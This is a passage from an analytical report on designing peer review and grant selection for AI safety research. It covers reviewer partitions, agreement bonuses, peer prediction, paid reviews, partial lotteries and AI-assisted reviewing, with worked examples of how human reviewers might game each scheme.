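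Dhull and colleagues also showed that 2k + 1 groups are always enough to keep all the similarity. Each person reviews k others and is reviewed by k, so they must be kept apart from at most 2k people, and with 2k + 1 groups there is always one that contains none of those people. But the organisers choose winners separately in each group, so smaller groups make the decisions less reliable. With two reviews each, a round could need as many as five groups, which would be unworkable if it had only two grants to give.

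The table gives the losses found with ICLR 2018 data. The first three rows cover a simplified case in which each person wrote one paper, with one, two or three reviews per paper. The other rows use the real authorship, with three reviews per paper.

| Way of choosing two groups | Similarity lost |
|---|---|
| One paper each, random | 15.9% to 19.0% |
| One paper each, colouring | 11.1% to 11.9% |
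| One paper each, cycle-breaking | 3.3% to 5.8% |
| Real authorship, random | 16.8% |
| Real authorship, adapted cycle-breaking | 11.7% |
| The same, with 53 prolific authors excused from reviewing | 8.9% |

The first three rows come from *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review*, a conference abstract by Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues about the same work. The full paper reports a lower loss, less than 1%, for cycle-breaking with one review each. Either way, most of cycle-breaking's advantage disappeared with real authorship, where the loss was close to the 11% that Xu and colleagues had found with a much less careful split. A loss of 9% to 12% is also similar to the loss from a 50% cap on matches on data from the same conference.

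These are averages, and a single paper can fare much worse. Dhull and colleagues proved that in some cases every split into two groups leaves a paper with no suitable reviewer, although each paper would have had one without the split. At ICLR 2018 their groups had similar scores and similar proportions of accepted papers, so if each group had been given a fixed quota, few good papers would have been rejected for being in a strong group. A funder awarding only two grants can't rely on such averages.

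### Motives that a partition leaves in place

The theorems about selecting applicants assume that people care only about their own success in the current round. If A dislikes B, or wants to stop B from hiring researchers whom A hopes to recruit next year, it can still give B a 4 so that D gets the grant. If A is close friends with F, it can overrate F's proposal. A funder that knew about the friendship could put A and F in the same group, but partitioning doesn't address undeclared ties.

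Loyalty to a research agenda may be a bigger problem in AI safety. People with the same agenda often write papers together, so a partition that keeps co-authors together could put one school of thought in each group. Each school's proposals would then go only to reviewers from the other. Fixed quotas would at least guarantee an unpopular agenda its share of the grants, but its critics would choose which of its proposals to fund. They could pick weak ones without hurting their own proposals' chances.

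Collusion across groups is even harder to prevent. In the first partition of the example round, A competes with C and E, while D competes with B and F. A reviews B, and D reviews C. Suppose A and D agree to give each other's strongest competitor a 4. B's mean falls to 5.5, so D wins with 6.0. If C's other reviewer gives it an honest 8, its mean falls to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6.0, and A wins with 7.0. A and D, the applicants in third and fourth place, take both grants. A ban on reciprocal reviews would not stop them, because they don't review each other.

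A rule that prevented even pairs of applicants from profiting in this way would have to ignore most of what the reviewers said. In Alon and colleagues' voting model, no such rule can guarantee more than k / (n − 1) of the best possible total when it chooses k of n people. For two places and six people, that is 40%, while choosing two people at random would achieve 33% on average. Exact Dollar Partition does prevent collusion among members of the same group, so Aziz and colleagues suggest grouping likely colluders together. A funder could do this with colleagues and known friends, provided the other groups had enough unconnected people to review them.

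## The case for rewarding honest ratings

A partition removes one reason for reviewers to mark rivals down, but it doesn't encourage them to read carefully. A funder could instead let applicants rate their direct competitors and reward them for doing it well. Ideally, the reward would make an honest rating the reviewer's best choice, a property called incentive compatibility. But nobody knows the correct rating for a research proposal, so the funder usually has to judge each reviewer by comparison with the others.

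### A bonus for agreement

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) once sent the astronomer Michael Merrifield 113 applications for telescope time and gave him three weeks to assess them. At 20 minutes each, they would have filled a working week. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), he and Donald Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting, proposed sharing this work among the applicants.

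Each applicant receives m proposals from others in their subfield and ranks them. Applicants who miss the deadline lose their own chance of telescope time. A reviewer's top choice gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and the last gets none. Each proposal's total points across reviewers determine its overall rank.

The observatory then checks how well each reviewer's list matches the order of the same proposals in the overall ranking:

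agreement = 1 − (sum of the differences in position) / (largest possible sum)

A reviewer whose list matches the overall ranking exactly scores 1, and one whose list is in reverse order scores 0. Suppose the overall ranking puts seven proposals in the order 1234567, and a reviewer ranked them 4157623. The differences in position add up to 18 and the largest possible sum is 24, so the reviewer's score is 1 − 18/24 = 0.25. Merrifield and Saari suggested that an observatory might move applicants up the final list if they scored above 0.6 and down if they scored below 0.3.

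They simulated a round with 100 applicants who could not distinguish between proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the overall ranking were about as large as this uncertainty. They then made 10% of the reviewers rank at random and 5% reverse their lists to cheat. The agreement score separated both groups fairly clearly from the competent reviewers, and removing the worst lists improved the ranking.

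The scheme has an odd requirement that applicants rank proposals in the order they expect the community to choose, whatever they think themselves. Merrifield and Saari worried most that this would lead to "conservative mediocrity", because reviewers would avoid supporting a long shot that others might dislike. They suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative proposals, so that each would expect the others to do so. That might help if the applicants agree on which speculative proposals are exciting.

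### The National Science Foundation's trial

NSF tried a version of the scheme on proposals submitted to its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme by 1 October 2013. According to NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, staff would sort the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40. There was no panel meeting. Each lead applicant had 30 days to write reviews of seven other proposals in their group and rank them, and anyone who failed to do so was disqualified.

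Applicants earned a bonus of

2a × (24 − d) / 24

where d is the sum of the differences in position and a is the average gap in score between neighbouring proposals. Perfect agreement was therefore worth about two places in the ranking. The reviewer in the example above, with d = 18, would have gained about half a place. Under Merrifield and Saari's suggested thresholds, the same reviewer would have moved down. The programme director used the adjusted ranking as advice and made the final decisions.

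A news summary, *A radical change in peer review*, reported that the reviews seemed about as good as those from NSF's usual process and that the trial had saved staff time and money. NSF officials were considering whether to extend it to other programmes. NSF (2016) listed the trial, as "Mechanism Design", among its experiments with the review process, but Dhull and colleagues describe NSF's use of the method as brief.

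The trial could not have shown whether the bonus made anyone more honest, because everyone in it could earn the bonus and there was no comparison group. Applicants who disliked the idea could wait for the next deadline in February, which may have left a more cooperative group. The good reviews might also have come from the threat of disqualification, or from each reviewer having only seven proposals to read, fewer than a panel member usually has.

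### What the bonus deters

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the NSF rules with 25 applicants and funding for 15% of them. Without a bonus, a borderline applicant could improve their chance of funding by as much as 30% by reversing their ranking of the other proposals. With the bonus, reversing the ranking reduced their chance by about 8%. The bonus also slightly distorted results when reviewers ranked honestly. If several reviewers saw an average proposal alongside weak ones, it could end up too high in the overall ranking. A careful reviewer who had a more representative set and ranked the proposal correctly would then lose part of the bonus. This changed applicants' chances by only about 4%, and Naghizadeh and Liu concluded that the bonus was worth having.

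But an applicant can cheat more subtly than by reversing the whole list. Suppose it thinks its closest rival is the best of its seven proposals. It ranks the rival fourth and moves the next three up one place each. If the overall ranking stays the same, the differences add up to 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the applicant's bonus falls from two places to one and a half. The rival loses 3 of its 42 possible points, or about 1.8 places in a group of 25 whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The applicant therefore gains about 1.3 places on its rival. It loses about one place to each of the three proposals it promoted, but this doesn't matter if they were too far behind to overtake it.

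The bonus is even weaker against collusion. Naghizadeh and Liu considered an applicant who helps an ally by ranking the ally's proposal first and reversing the order of the rest. In one case, this reduced the helper's chance of funding by about 0.3% and improved the ally's by nearly 30%. A helper whose own proposal is hopeless has nothing to lose, so someone could submit a weak proposal just to get a chance to promote a friend's. If the funder assigned reviewers at random, with 25 applicants and seven reviews each, the chance of being assigned the friend's proposal would be 7 in 24, or about 29%.

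They also simulated a proposal that divided honest reviewers into enthusiasts and sceptics. This division made a strong proposal less likely to win funding, because the enthusiasts could hardly raise its already high ranking, while the sceptics could lower it. It made a mediocre proposal more likely to win funding, because a few enthusiasts could lift it towards the borderline. Reviewers of a divisive proposal also tended to lose part of their bonus, since they could not all agree with the overall ranking.

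This is a serious problem for AI safety, where researchers disagree about which agendas are worth pursuing. A reviewer with a minority view would often rank proposals differently from the group, and the scheme would treat that disagreement like carelessness or sabotage.

### The bonus in the example round

Suppose the funder in the example round deducts 0.4 of a point from A's mean for every point of difference between A's and E's ratings of B. For simplicity, this is the only deduction. A's mean is 7.0 before the deduction, E gives B a 7, and A thinks B deserves an 8.

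| A's rating of B | B's mean | A's mean after the deduction | Winner of the second grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 7.5 | 6.6 | B |
| 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | A and B tie |
| 6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | A |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | A |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | D, with 6.0 |

If A gives B a 4, it loses 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points and falls to 5.8, so D overtakes it. If A rates B honestly, it ends up with 6.6. A doesn't get a grant either way, but it no longer has a reason to give B a 4.

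A can still win by cheating more carefully. If A gives B a 6 instead of an honest 8, A loses the same 0.4, because both ratings are one point away from E's 7. The 6 lowers B's mean to 6.5, just below A's 6.6.

The deduction is too small. A supplies half of B's ratings, so each point A takes off its rating lowers B's mean by half a point. Once A's rating is below E's, A loses only 0.4 for each further point, so it gains on B until D overtakes them both. A deduction of more than half a point for each point would stop A from getting ahead of B. A could still tie with B by giving it a 7, but it would have to guess E's rating in advance.

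A larger deduction also penalizes honest reviewers more. Suppose A discovers that B's dataset is contaminated and honestly rates the proposal a 4. If E misses the problem and gives it a 7, a deduction of 0.6 per point would take 1.8 points off A's mean. A knows B's topic better than E does, but the funder would punish A for using that knowledge.

Reviewers have the same reason to hide enthusiasm. Suppose A thinks an unusual proposal deserves a 9 but expects the other reviewer to say 7. With a penalty of 0.4 per point of difference, A would expect to lose 0.8 by saying 9 and nothing by saying 7. If both reviewers said 7, the funder wouldn't know that its best-informed reviewer thought the proposal was exceptional. Naghizadeh and Liu compare this incentive to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by picking the face they expect everyone else to pick.

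### Distributed review without the bonus

Astronomers have made more use of the other half of Merrifield and Saari's idea, distributed peer review, in which every applicant must review some of the other applications in the round. Heavy workloads help explain why, since referees at ESO typically had more than 70 proposals each, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). When applicants do the reviewing, the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, and people who submit several proposals have to do more of the reviewing.

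The Gemini Observatory compared the system with its usual committee in 2014. After the regular deadline, it invited the leaders of Canadian proposals to review one another's applications. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between their ranking and the committee's grades, and agreement about the weakest proposals. But the proposals the committee rated highest were not in the trial. One reason people gave for declining was that they expected to get telescope time anyway. The trial therefore gives little evidence of whether applicants would recognise the best work, which is what matters most to a funder with few grants to give.

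Gemini later used distributed review for a fast-turnaround scheme covering up to 10% of its telescope time. The ALMA observatory then tried it on 249 proposals in a supplementary round. Most reviewers and lead applicants supported using it for smaller proposals, and ALMA extended it to its next main round. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), no observatory had previously used distributed review to allocate most of its time. The support is encouraging, but applicants might like a process because it is quick or fair without knowing whether it chose the best science.

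These observatories apparently adopted the duty to review without the bonus for agreement, whereas NSF's trial had both. Without a bonus, reviewers have no reason to hide an unusual opinion, but the funder also has no direct way to discourage A from marking B down. Distributed review offers some protection, since a rival who gives one of seven ratings has less influence than one who gives one of two. In the astronomers' version, reviewers also don't meet or discuss the proposals, which limits a rival's influence over the others.

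The Hubble Space Telescope programme has used a similar process with reviewers from outside the applicant teams. This keeps the workload small and removes the direct competition, but the organisers have to find enough people who haven't applied, which would be the hard part in AI safety.

Research funders have been slower to follow. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a trial in 2016 but did not publish the results. The UK government's 2026 guidance, mentioned earlier, is a more recent example. Science's *Should grant applicants judge competitors' proposals?* also reported on two real-world tests and noted that some of the extra reviewers may lack expertise. That concern is greater in a broad AI safety round, where an applicant who works on model evaluations may have to judge a proof in learning theory.

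### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward agreement only when it is informative. In one simple version, a reviewer who rates a proposal gains a point for matching a colleague's rating of it, and loses a point for matching the colleague's rating of a different proposal, which the organisers pick at random. Someone who calls every proposal weak will match both ratings equally often, so they will earn nothing on average.

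Suppose one proposal in ten is strong, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether a proposal is strong or weak. Reviewers will then call 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of proposals strong. If one reviewer thinks a proposal is strong, the chance that it really is strong is only 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, because strong proposals are rare. The chance that a second reviewer will also call it strong is therefore about 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or 38%.

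| What the reviewer says | Chance of matching the colleague on this proposal | Chance of matching on another proposal | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (honest) | 38% | 26% | +0.12 |
| Weak | 62% | 74% | −0.12 |

A simple agreement bonus would encourage the reviewer to call the proposal weak, because the colleague probably will. Peer prediction instead rewards the reviewer's honest rating of "strong", because the colleague is more likely than usual to call this proposal strong. This solves part of the problem with unusual proposals, because reviewers can be rewarded for a rare rating when their evidence suggests that others are more likely than usual to give it too.

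The payments don't encourage honesty when a reviewer knows that others will miss what they have seen. If A knows that the other reviewer dislikes all theoretical work, A's own opinion of a brilliant theoretical proposal doesn't help A predict that reviewer's rating, and A would do better to call the proposal weak. The calculation also assumes that the other reviewer is honest and that the two err independently. Two reviewers from the same school of thought would often make the same mistakes, and the payments would reward them for it.

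Reviewers could also earn more by agreeing on something that has little to do with quality. If half the proposals came from famous groups, and two reviewers rated all of those strong and the rest weak, their ratings would always match on the same proposal and would match on different proposals about half the time. They would earn an average of about 0.5 per review without reading the proposals, while honest reviewers in the example above would earn only about 0.06.

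That average is also very small compared with the variation due to luck, since each comparison pays −1, 0 or 1. An organiser would need many ratings from the same people to tell good reviewers from lucky ones, and the example round has only two from each reviewer. The payment would also have to be worth more than the reviewer could gain by lying. A few hundred dollars would hardly deter someone whose dishonest rating could win them a large grant.

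### Asking authors to rank their own papers

The isotonic mechanism, devised by the statistician Weijie Su, takes its extra information from the authors. It is for conferences at which an author has submitted several papers. The author ranks them from best to worst, and the organisers adjust the reviewers' average ratings so that they no longer contradict the author's ranking. They choose the adjusted ratings that minimise

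the sum of (adjusted rating − reviewers' rating)² over the author's papers

Suppose the reviewers give an average of 6 to paper P, 7 to Q and 4 to R, and the author says P is the best and R the worst. The reviewers and the author disagree only about the order of P and Q, so both get an adjusted rating of 6.5, while R stays at 4.

Authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if three assumptions hold. First, they know the true order. Second, the random errors in the ratings follow the same pattern for every paper. Third, the benefit to the author adds up across papers and rises faster at higher ratings, so that an increase from 7 to 8 is worth more than one from 4 to 5.

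That last assumption doesn't fit a conference that only accepts or rejects papers. Suppose an author expects P to get an 8 and Q to get a 5. An honest ranking leaves those ratings unchanged, while the opposite ranking changes both to 6.5. If the author's benefit from each paper is the square of its rating, the honest ranking yields 64 + 25 = 89 and the opposite ranking yields 2 × 42.25 = 84.5. But if the conference accepts every paper with a rating of at least 6, and the author cares only about the number accepted, then lying is better for the author because it gets Q accepted as well as P.

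Su and his colleagues tested the mechanism at ICML in 2023 by asking authors with several submissions to rank them. Ratings adjusted using these rankings were better than the raw ratings at estimating a paper's expected rating from reviewers. This suggests that authors know something useful about the relative quality of their papers. However, the conference did not use the rankings to make decisions, so authors had little reason to lie. They might be less honest if the rankings affected acceptance.

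The mechanism offers only limited protection from a biased reviewer. Suppose a rival drags paper P's average down from 8 to 5, and the author's other paper, Q, has a 6. If the author honestly ranks P above Q, both papers get 5.5, which raises P by half a point and lowers Q by the same amount. If the rival marks down both papers equally, the ranking doesn't reveal the bias. The mechanism also needs authors with at least two submissions, so it wouldn't work in the example round, where each applicant has one proposal.

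### Paying for good reviews

The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers for the quality and speed of their work rather than for agreeing with one another. The people behind the Journal first tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, they offered one reviewer another $100 to write a reviewer abstract, a short public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The payments came to about $850 per paper.

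Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to respond during the discussion that followed. This might be a reason to tie payment to the whole discussion, although the conference's own deadlines may have motivated the early work. The organisers had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when they described the trial.

The Alignment Journal's plans before its launch set out a more generous schedule:

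| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100, plus $20 per page without appendices |
| Excellent review | Double the base |
| Speed | $100 for each week before the four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $300 |

A reviewer who submitted an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. An excellent review submitted two weeks early would earn $1,200 ($1,000 + $200), plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The Journal considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

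The Journal intended to adjust the schedule after seeing how quickly reviews arrived, whether editors agreed about their quality and how satisfied authors were, and to drop the payments if they had perverse effects. It might limit the number of pages that count toward payment, so that long papers don't become too expensive. It also suggested dividing a pot of money among reviewers according to what they thought of one another's reviews. That would bring back the problem with agreement bonuses, because a reviewer who disagreed with the others would need their approval to be paid well.

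If editors judge the quality of reviews, reviewers can disagree with one another without losing money, as long as they argue their case well. But the editors then have their own conflict of interest, and the Journal worried that they might pay their friends more. Under its schedule, an editor who rated a friend's review of a 20-page paper excellent would give the friend an extra $500. Reviewers might also suspect that editors paid more for favourable reviews, or argue about whether their work deserved the higher rate. A second editor could rate the reviews without seeing the reviewers' names, which would help with favouritism unless the writing revealed who the reviewer was.

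Some reviewers can't accept the money. The Journal expected these to include most people who work for government bodies such as UK AISI or the US national laboratories, as well as foreign graduate students on education visas. It planned to let reviewers have their payment donated to a non-profit, but admitted this was a much weaker incentive. The restriction is unfortunate, because a government researcher may be one of the few specialists who neither works for an AI company nor owns shares in one.

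Paying reviewers for the quality of their reports also does little to stop a knowledgeable, hostile rival from exaggerating a paper's faults. The rival can earn double for a prompt, detailed and technically impressive report, and the editor would have to know the subject well to notice the exaggeration.

Reviewer abstracts may do more to encourage honesty, because other researchers can compare them with the paper. The Journal planned to publish reviewers' names by default when it accepted a paper, and to let reviewers sign the abstract. A reviewer who overpraised a friend's work would then have their name attached to the praise. Authors could ask for changes to an abstract and withdraw the paper if they could not reach an agreement. The organisers had worried about arguments over the ODYSSEY abstracts but saw very few.

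But when the Journal rejects a paper, it publishes neither an abstract nor the reviewers' names. According to the plans, a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without being identified, as at traditional journals. Reviewers who favour their friends therefore risk more embarrassment than those who block their rivals.

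## The case for relying less on reviewers' scores

Paying for good reviews, partitioning applicants and randomising assignments can all make ratings fairer. Funders and conferences can also rely less on ratings, by deciding close calls at random or asking an AI system for another opinion. The main argument for this is that whether a submission succeeds already depends a great deal on who happens to review it.

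### How much reviewers disagree

In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the conference repeated the experiment in 2021. The organisers copied a random 10% of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, who did not know a second committee existed. The table combines the 2021 results with figures for 2014 from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

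| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Both times, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of these papers were borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

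The committees disagreed most about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only three in common. This is discouraging for a funder that can afford only a few grants. Grant reviewers showed a similar pattern in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, where pairs agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

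Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of marking harshly, so correcting for strict and lenient markers would help little. Earlier studies they cite put the reliability of a single reviewer's rating between 0.17 and 0.37, where 1 means that all the variation comes from the applications. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of 0.75. In the invented field of 30 specialists, where only about seven are free to review, the funder would often have too few.

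*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports very high agreement among the experts who rated proposals for a European Union scheme. Some disagreement is also useful, because two reviewers who always agree may be missing the same things.

### Why one rating can decide the outcome

Wu (2023) points out in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* that funders with little money set their cut-off close to the top of the scale, so one very negative review can sink a proposal that everyone else liked. Suppose four reviewers would honestly give a proposal a 9 out of 10. If one of them is a friend of the applicant and gives it a 10 instead, the mean rises by 0.25. If one is a rival and gives it a 1, the mean falls by 2, so a rival has much more influence than a friend near the top of the scale. Wu also notes that reviewers lower their scores more readily than they raise them,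 so discussion can make this worse.

Noise also makes sabotage harder to tell from honest disagreement, though software can catch some obvious cases. At AAAI in 2022, reviewers rated papers on eight criteria and gave an overall recommendation. In *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, Gouk and Shah used all the reviews to learn how the criteria usually translate into a recommendation. They found 177 reviews whose recommendation differed from the expected one by at least two points out of ten, and alerted the people overseeing those papers. This method might expose a rival who praised a paper's soundness and originality but recommended rejection, but a more careful rival would lower the criteria ratings too.

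### How partial lotteries work

If two committees would choose differently between two proposals, a funder might as well draw lots. In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly best proposals and draws lots among those that reviewers cannot separate. New Zealand's Health Research Council started using lotteries in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019 (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025, *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*). Supporters hope that lotteries will save panels from arguing over tiny differences, help risky projects and limit the effect of reviewers' bias.

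The funder must first decide which proposals enter the draw. The simplest rule is to set a minimum standard and draw among all the proposals that meet it, but then an excellent proposal can lose to an adequate one. Many funders avoid this by adding a second, higher threshold and funding everything above it.

The Swiss funder instead estimates each proposal's quality, with a range of uncertainty, using a statistical model that adjusts for strict and lenient reviewers. If it can afford 100 grants, it places a provisional funding line at the 100th-highest estimate. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and chooses among the rest by lottery.

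A funder without such a model can use the range from the lowest to the highest rating, or recalculate the mean while leaving out one reviewer at a time. For ratings of 9, 8 and 4, the first method gives a range of 4 to 9 and the second gives 6.0 to 8.5. If some panel members didn't rate a proposal, the funder can fill the gaps first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. It can also try different weights for criteria such as originality and feasibility.

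Goldberg, Fanti and Shah devised a method called MERIT for choosing the odds. It treats any ranking that fits the ranges as possibly true, and picks the odds that will select the most top proposals, on average, under the least favourable of those rankings. Suppose one grant remains and the ranges of two proposals overlap. If the funder simply picks one, in the worst case it funds the weaker proposal, whereas a coin toss gives the better proposal a ½ chance, whichever it is. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range is higher.

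The worst case matters only if the funder distrusts its own estimates. Goldberg and colleagues proved that a funder with a complete and correct statistical model of its reviews can always do at least as well without a lottery. In their simulations based on such a model, MERIT performed about as well on average as the Swiss rule. By their own worst-case measure, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals. MERIT also assumes that every grant is the same size, which is rarely true in AI safety.

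A lottery may also change fewer decisions than its supporters or critics expect. In the Swiss funder's 2020 data on 353 proposals, both methods funded about 28% outright and entered fewer than 4% in the draw, with reviewers' scores deciding the rest.

### The lottery in the example round

Suppose the funder in the example round funds any proposal with a mean of at least 8, rejects any below 7, and draws lots among the others for whatever money is left. With honest ratings, C gets one grant, and A and B each have a ½ chance of getting the other. If A gives B a 6 instead of an 8, B's mean falls to 6.5. B is then rejected, and A is certain to get the second grant.

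The lottery halves what A gains by cheating, since without it cheating would raise A's chance of a grant from 0 to 1. But it also gives B a reason to cheat. In the original round, B would have won a grant without cheating. Now it can raise its chance from ½ to 1 by giving A a 6 instead of a 7. If both cheat, both drop out and the second grant goes unspent.

The other rules produce different incentives. Suppose C received two 8s and A two 7s, E gave B a 7, and no rating of D, E or F was above 6. The funder uses the lowest and highest ratings as each proposal's range and counts ranges that touch as overlapping. A's chance of a grant is then as follows:

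| Rule | A rates B 8 (honest) | A rates B 6 | A rates B 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed thresholds | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Swiss rule | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| MERIT | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clipped Linear Lottery | 42% | 58% | 75% |

Under MERIT, A gains nothing, because E's 7 keeps the top of B's range level with A's. But this protection depends on E's score. If E had given B a 6, A could have pushed B out of the draw and won by also giving B a 6.

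Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested how sensitive partial lotteries are to a single rating. They used real reviews from NeurIPS and ICLR to simulate choosing which accepted papers would get a talk. Under both MERIT and the Swiss rule, changing one review's score by one point in some cases changed a paper's chance of being selected by more than 0.3.

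Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery in the last row, has no sharp boundary. It sets

chance of funding = w × mean rating + b

and treats any result above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. The funder chooses w, which determines how much each point is worth, and software finds the b that makes the chances add up to the number of grants. With w = 0.5 and honest ratings, C has a 92% chance, B 67% and A 42%. The average quality of the funded proposals is the same as under the fixed thresholds, but A can raise its chance by at most 33 percentage points instead of 50.

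The disadvantage is that C, which both reviewers thought was the best proposal, now has an 8% chance of getting nothing. A funder could reduce that risk by choosing a larger w, but then each dishonest point would also have more effect on the outcome.

### What funders' trials have found

Goldberg and colleagues cite two trials of lotteries. The British Academy extended its lottery in 2025 after the diversity of its applicants and award holders increased. A German funding line that held its lottery before peer review selected more women and had lower estimated costs. These results are good reasons to keep experimenting, but they don't show whether a lottery selects better research or makes reviewers less likely to mark down rivals.

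The order of the lottery and the review affects how a hostile reviewer can harm a rival's application. If the funder draws lots first, the reviewer can mark the rival down only after the draw. If reviewers decide who enters the draw, they can keep a rival out, but they can't influence the draw itself.

### AI reviews of papers

AI systems offer another way to rely less on reviewers with private stakes. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. Producing the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, according to the Alignment Journal's survey of such tools. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse at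 avoiding trivial complaints, technical mistakes of their own and bad suggestions, and people also criticised the AI reviews' judgment of novelty and importance.

Only 13.8% of reviewers in the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Participation was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. The survey shows that many respondents found the AI reviews useful, but it can't show that AAAI accepted better papers.

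In 2025, ICLR instead used AI to improve human reviews. Software checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, rude language and criticisms that the paper had already answered. Reviewers received private suggestions that they were free to ignore, and 27% revised their reviews. Human judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But a clearer review isn't necessarily fairer. Asking a rival to be more specific could expose an empty criticism, or it could help the rival make a more convincing attack.

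Besides using language models to find reviewers, the Alignment Journal plans to have AI look for errors that an editor can check before sending a paper out. It also expects to buy AI reports, at about $30 each, and to show them to reviewers only after they have submitted their own reviews. Reviewers who saw an AI report earlier might anchor on it and judge the paper less independently. The delay would offer only partial protection, because the Journal would let reviewers use AI tools if they disclosed it, and a reviewer could already have read a similar report.

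### AI reviews of grant proposals

Proposals are harder to test because funders and applicants keep them secret. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, obtained six proposals that computer scientists at one university had written for a UK research council. They inserted 42 kinds of flaw, such as an inflated budget or a missing team member, one at a time into the proposals or the funder's call. The language model they asked to review the proposals noticed only 21.2% of the flaws.

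Of the three ways of using a model to review proposals, reviewing section by section worked best. A "council" of five simulated reviewers with different priorities did no better than a single review, although it cost much more. The model's scores were inconsistent when it scored the same proposal repeatedly, with reliability of 0.14 for the single review, 0.11 for the council and 0.50 for the section-by-section method.

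The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, and the best models of 2026 would probably do better. The Alignment Journal cites very preliminary results from the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Across roughly 33 to 45 finished papers, the strongest models' overall ratings matched human ratings about as closely as human ratings matched each other, although the estimates were uncertain.

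The model clearly identified only about 8% of the flaws in a team's competence. Friends and former colleagues have the most to offer in judging competence, so AI may be least able to replace them there.

Some funders use simpler AI tools at an earlier stage. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation uses an algorithm to flag applications unlikely to succeed. A human expert then decides whether to remove them. A similar process could help AI safety funders screen expressions of interest, but only if the expert looks closely enough to overrule the algorithm.

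### Whether an AI reviewer has a stake

An AI system doesn't compete with applicants for grants or have friends among them. The Alignment Journal is following one proposal in which authors and reviewers would argue their case before an AI arbitrator, which the Journal describes as a potential neutral third party. However, the companies that build these systems have their own interests. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's pilot, and a safety conference that accepted a similar offer might ask an OpenAI model to review a paper about the dangers of OpenAI models. There is no sign that the donation distorted AAAI's reviews, but a conference could check for such bias by having models from several companies review the same papers.

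The model may also have learned human biases. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that an algorithm that closely matches past reviewers may just be copying their prejudices, for example against people who write in a second language. A model trained to agree with safety funders' past decisions could similarly learn which research agendas they liked.

An AI reviewer might also favour AI-written text. Organisers could test this by asking it to review a human-written proposal and an AI-written version with the same content. Thorne and colleagues' experiment varied the flaws instead, so it doesn't answer this question. The answer matters to the Alignment Journal, which expects to treat obviously AI-generated text as a warning sign of low quality.

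Even without any such bias, a model can make the same mistake in every review. If three human reviewers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual proposal, and their errors are independent, a majority will reject it about 10% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same error rate, but whose errors always coincided, would reject it 20% of the time. Thorne and colleagues' council performed poorly, which suggests that giving one model several personalities doesn't solve this. A model used by every funder could also block a research agenda everywhere, whereas a human reviewer who dislikes the agenda affects only the few proposals they read.

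Authors may also learn to write in ways that influence the AI reviewer instead of improving the research.

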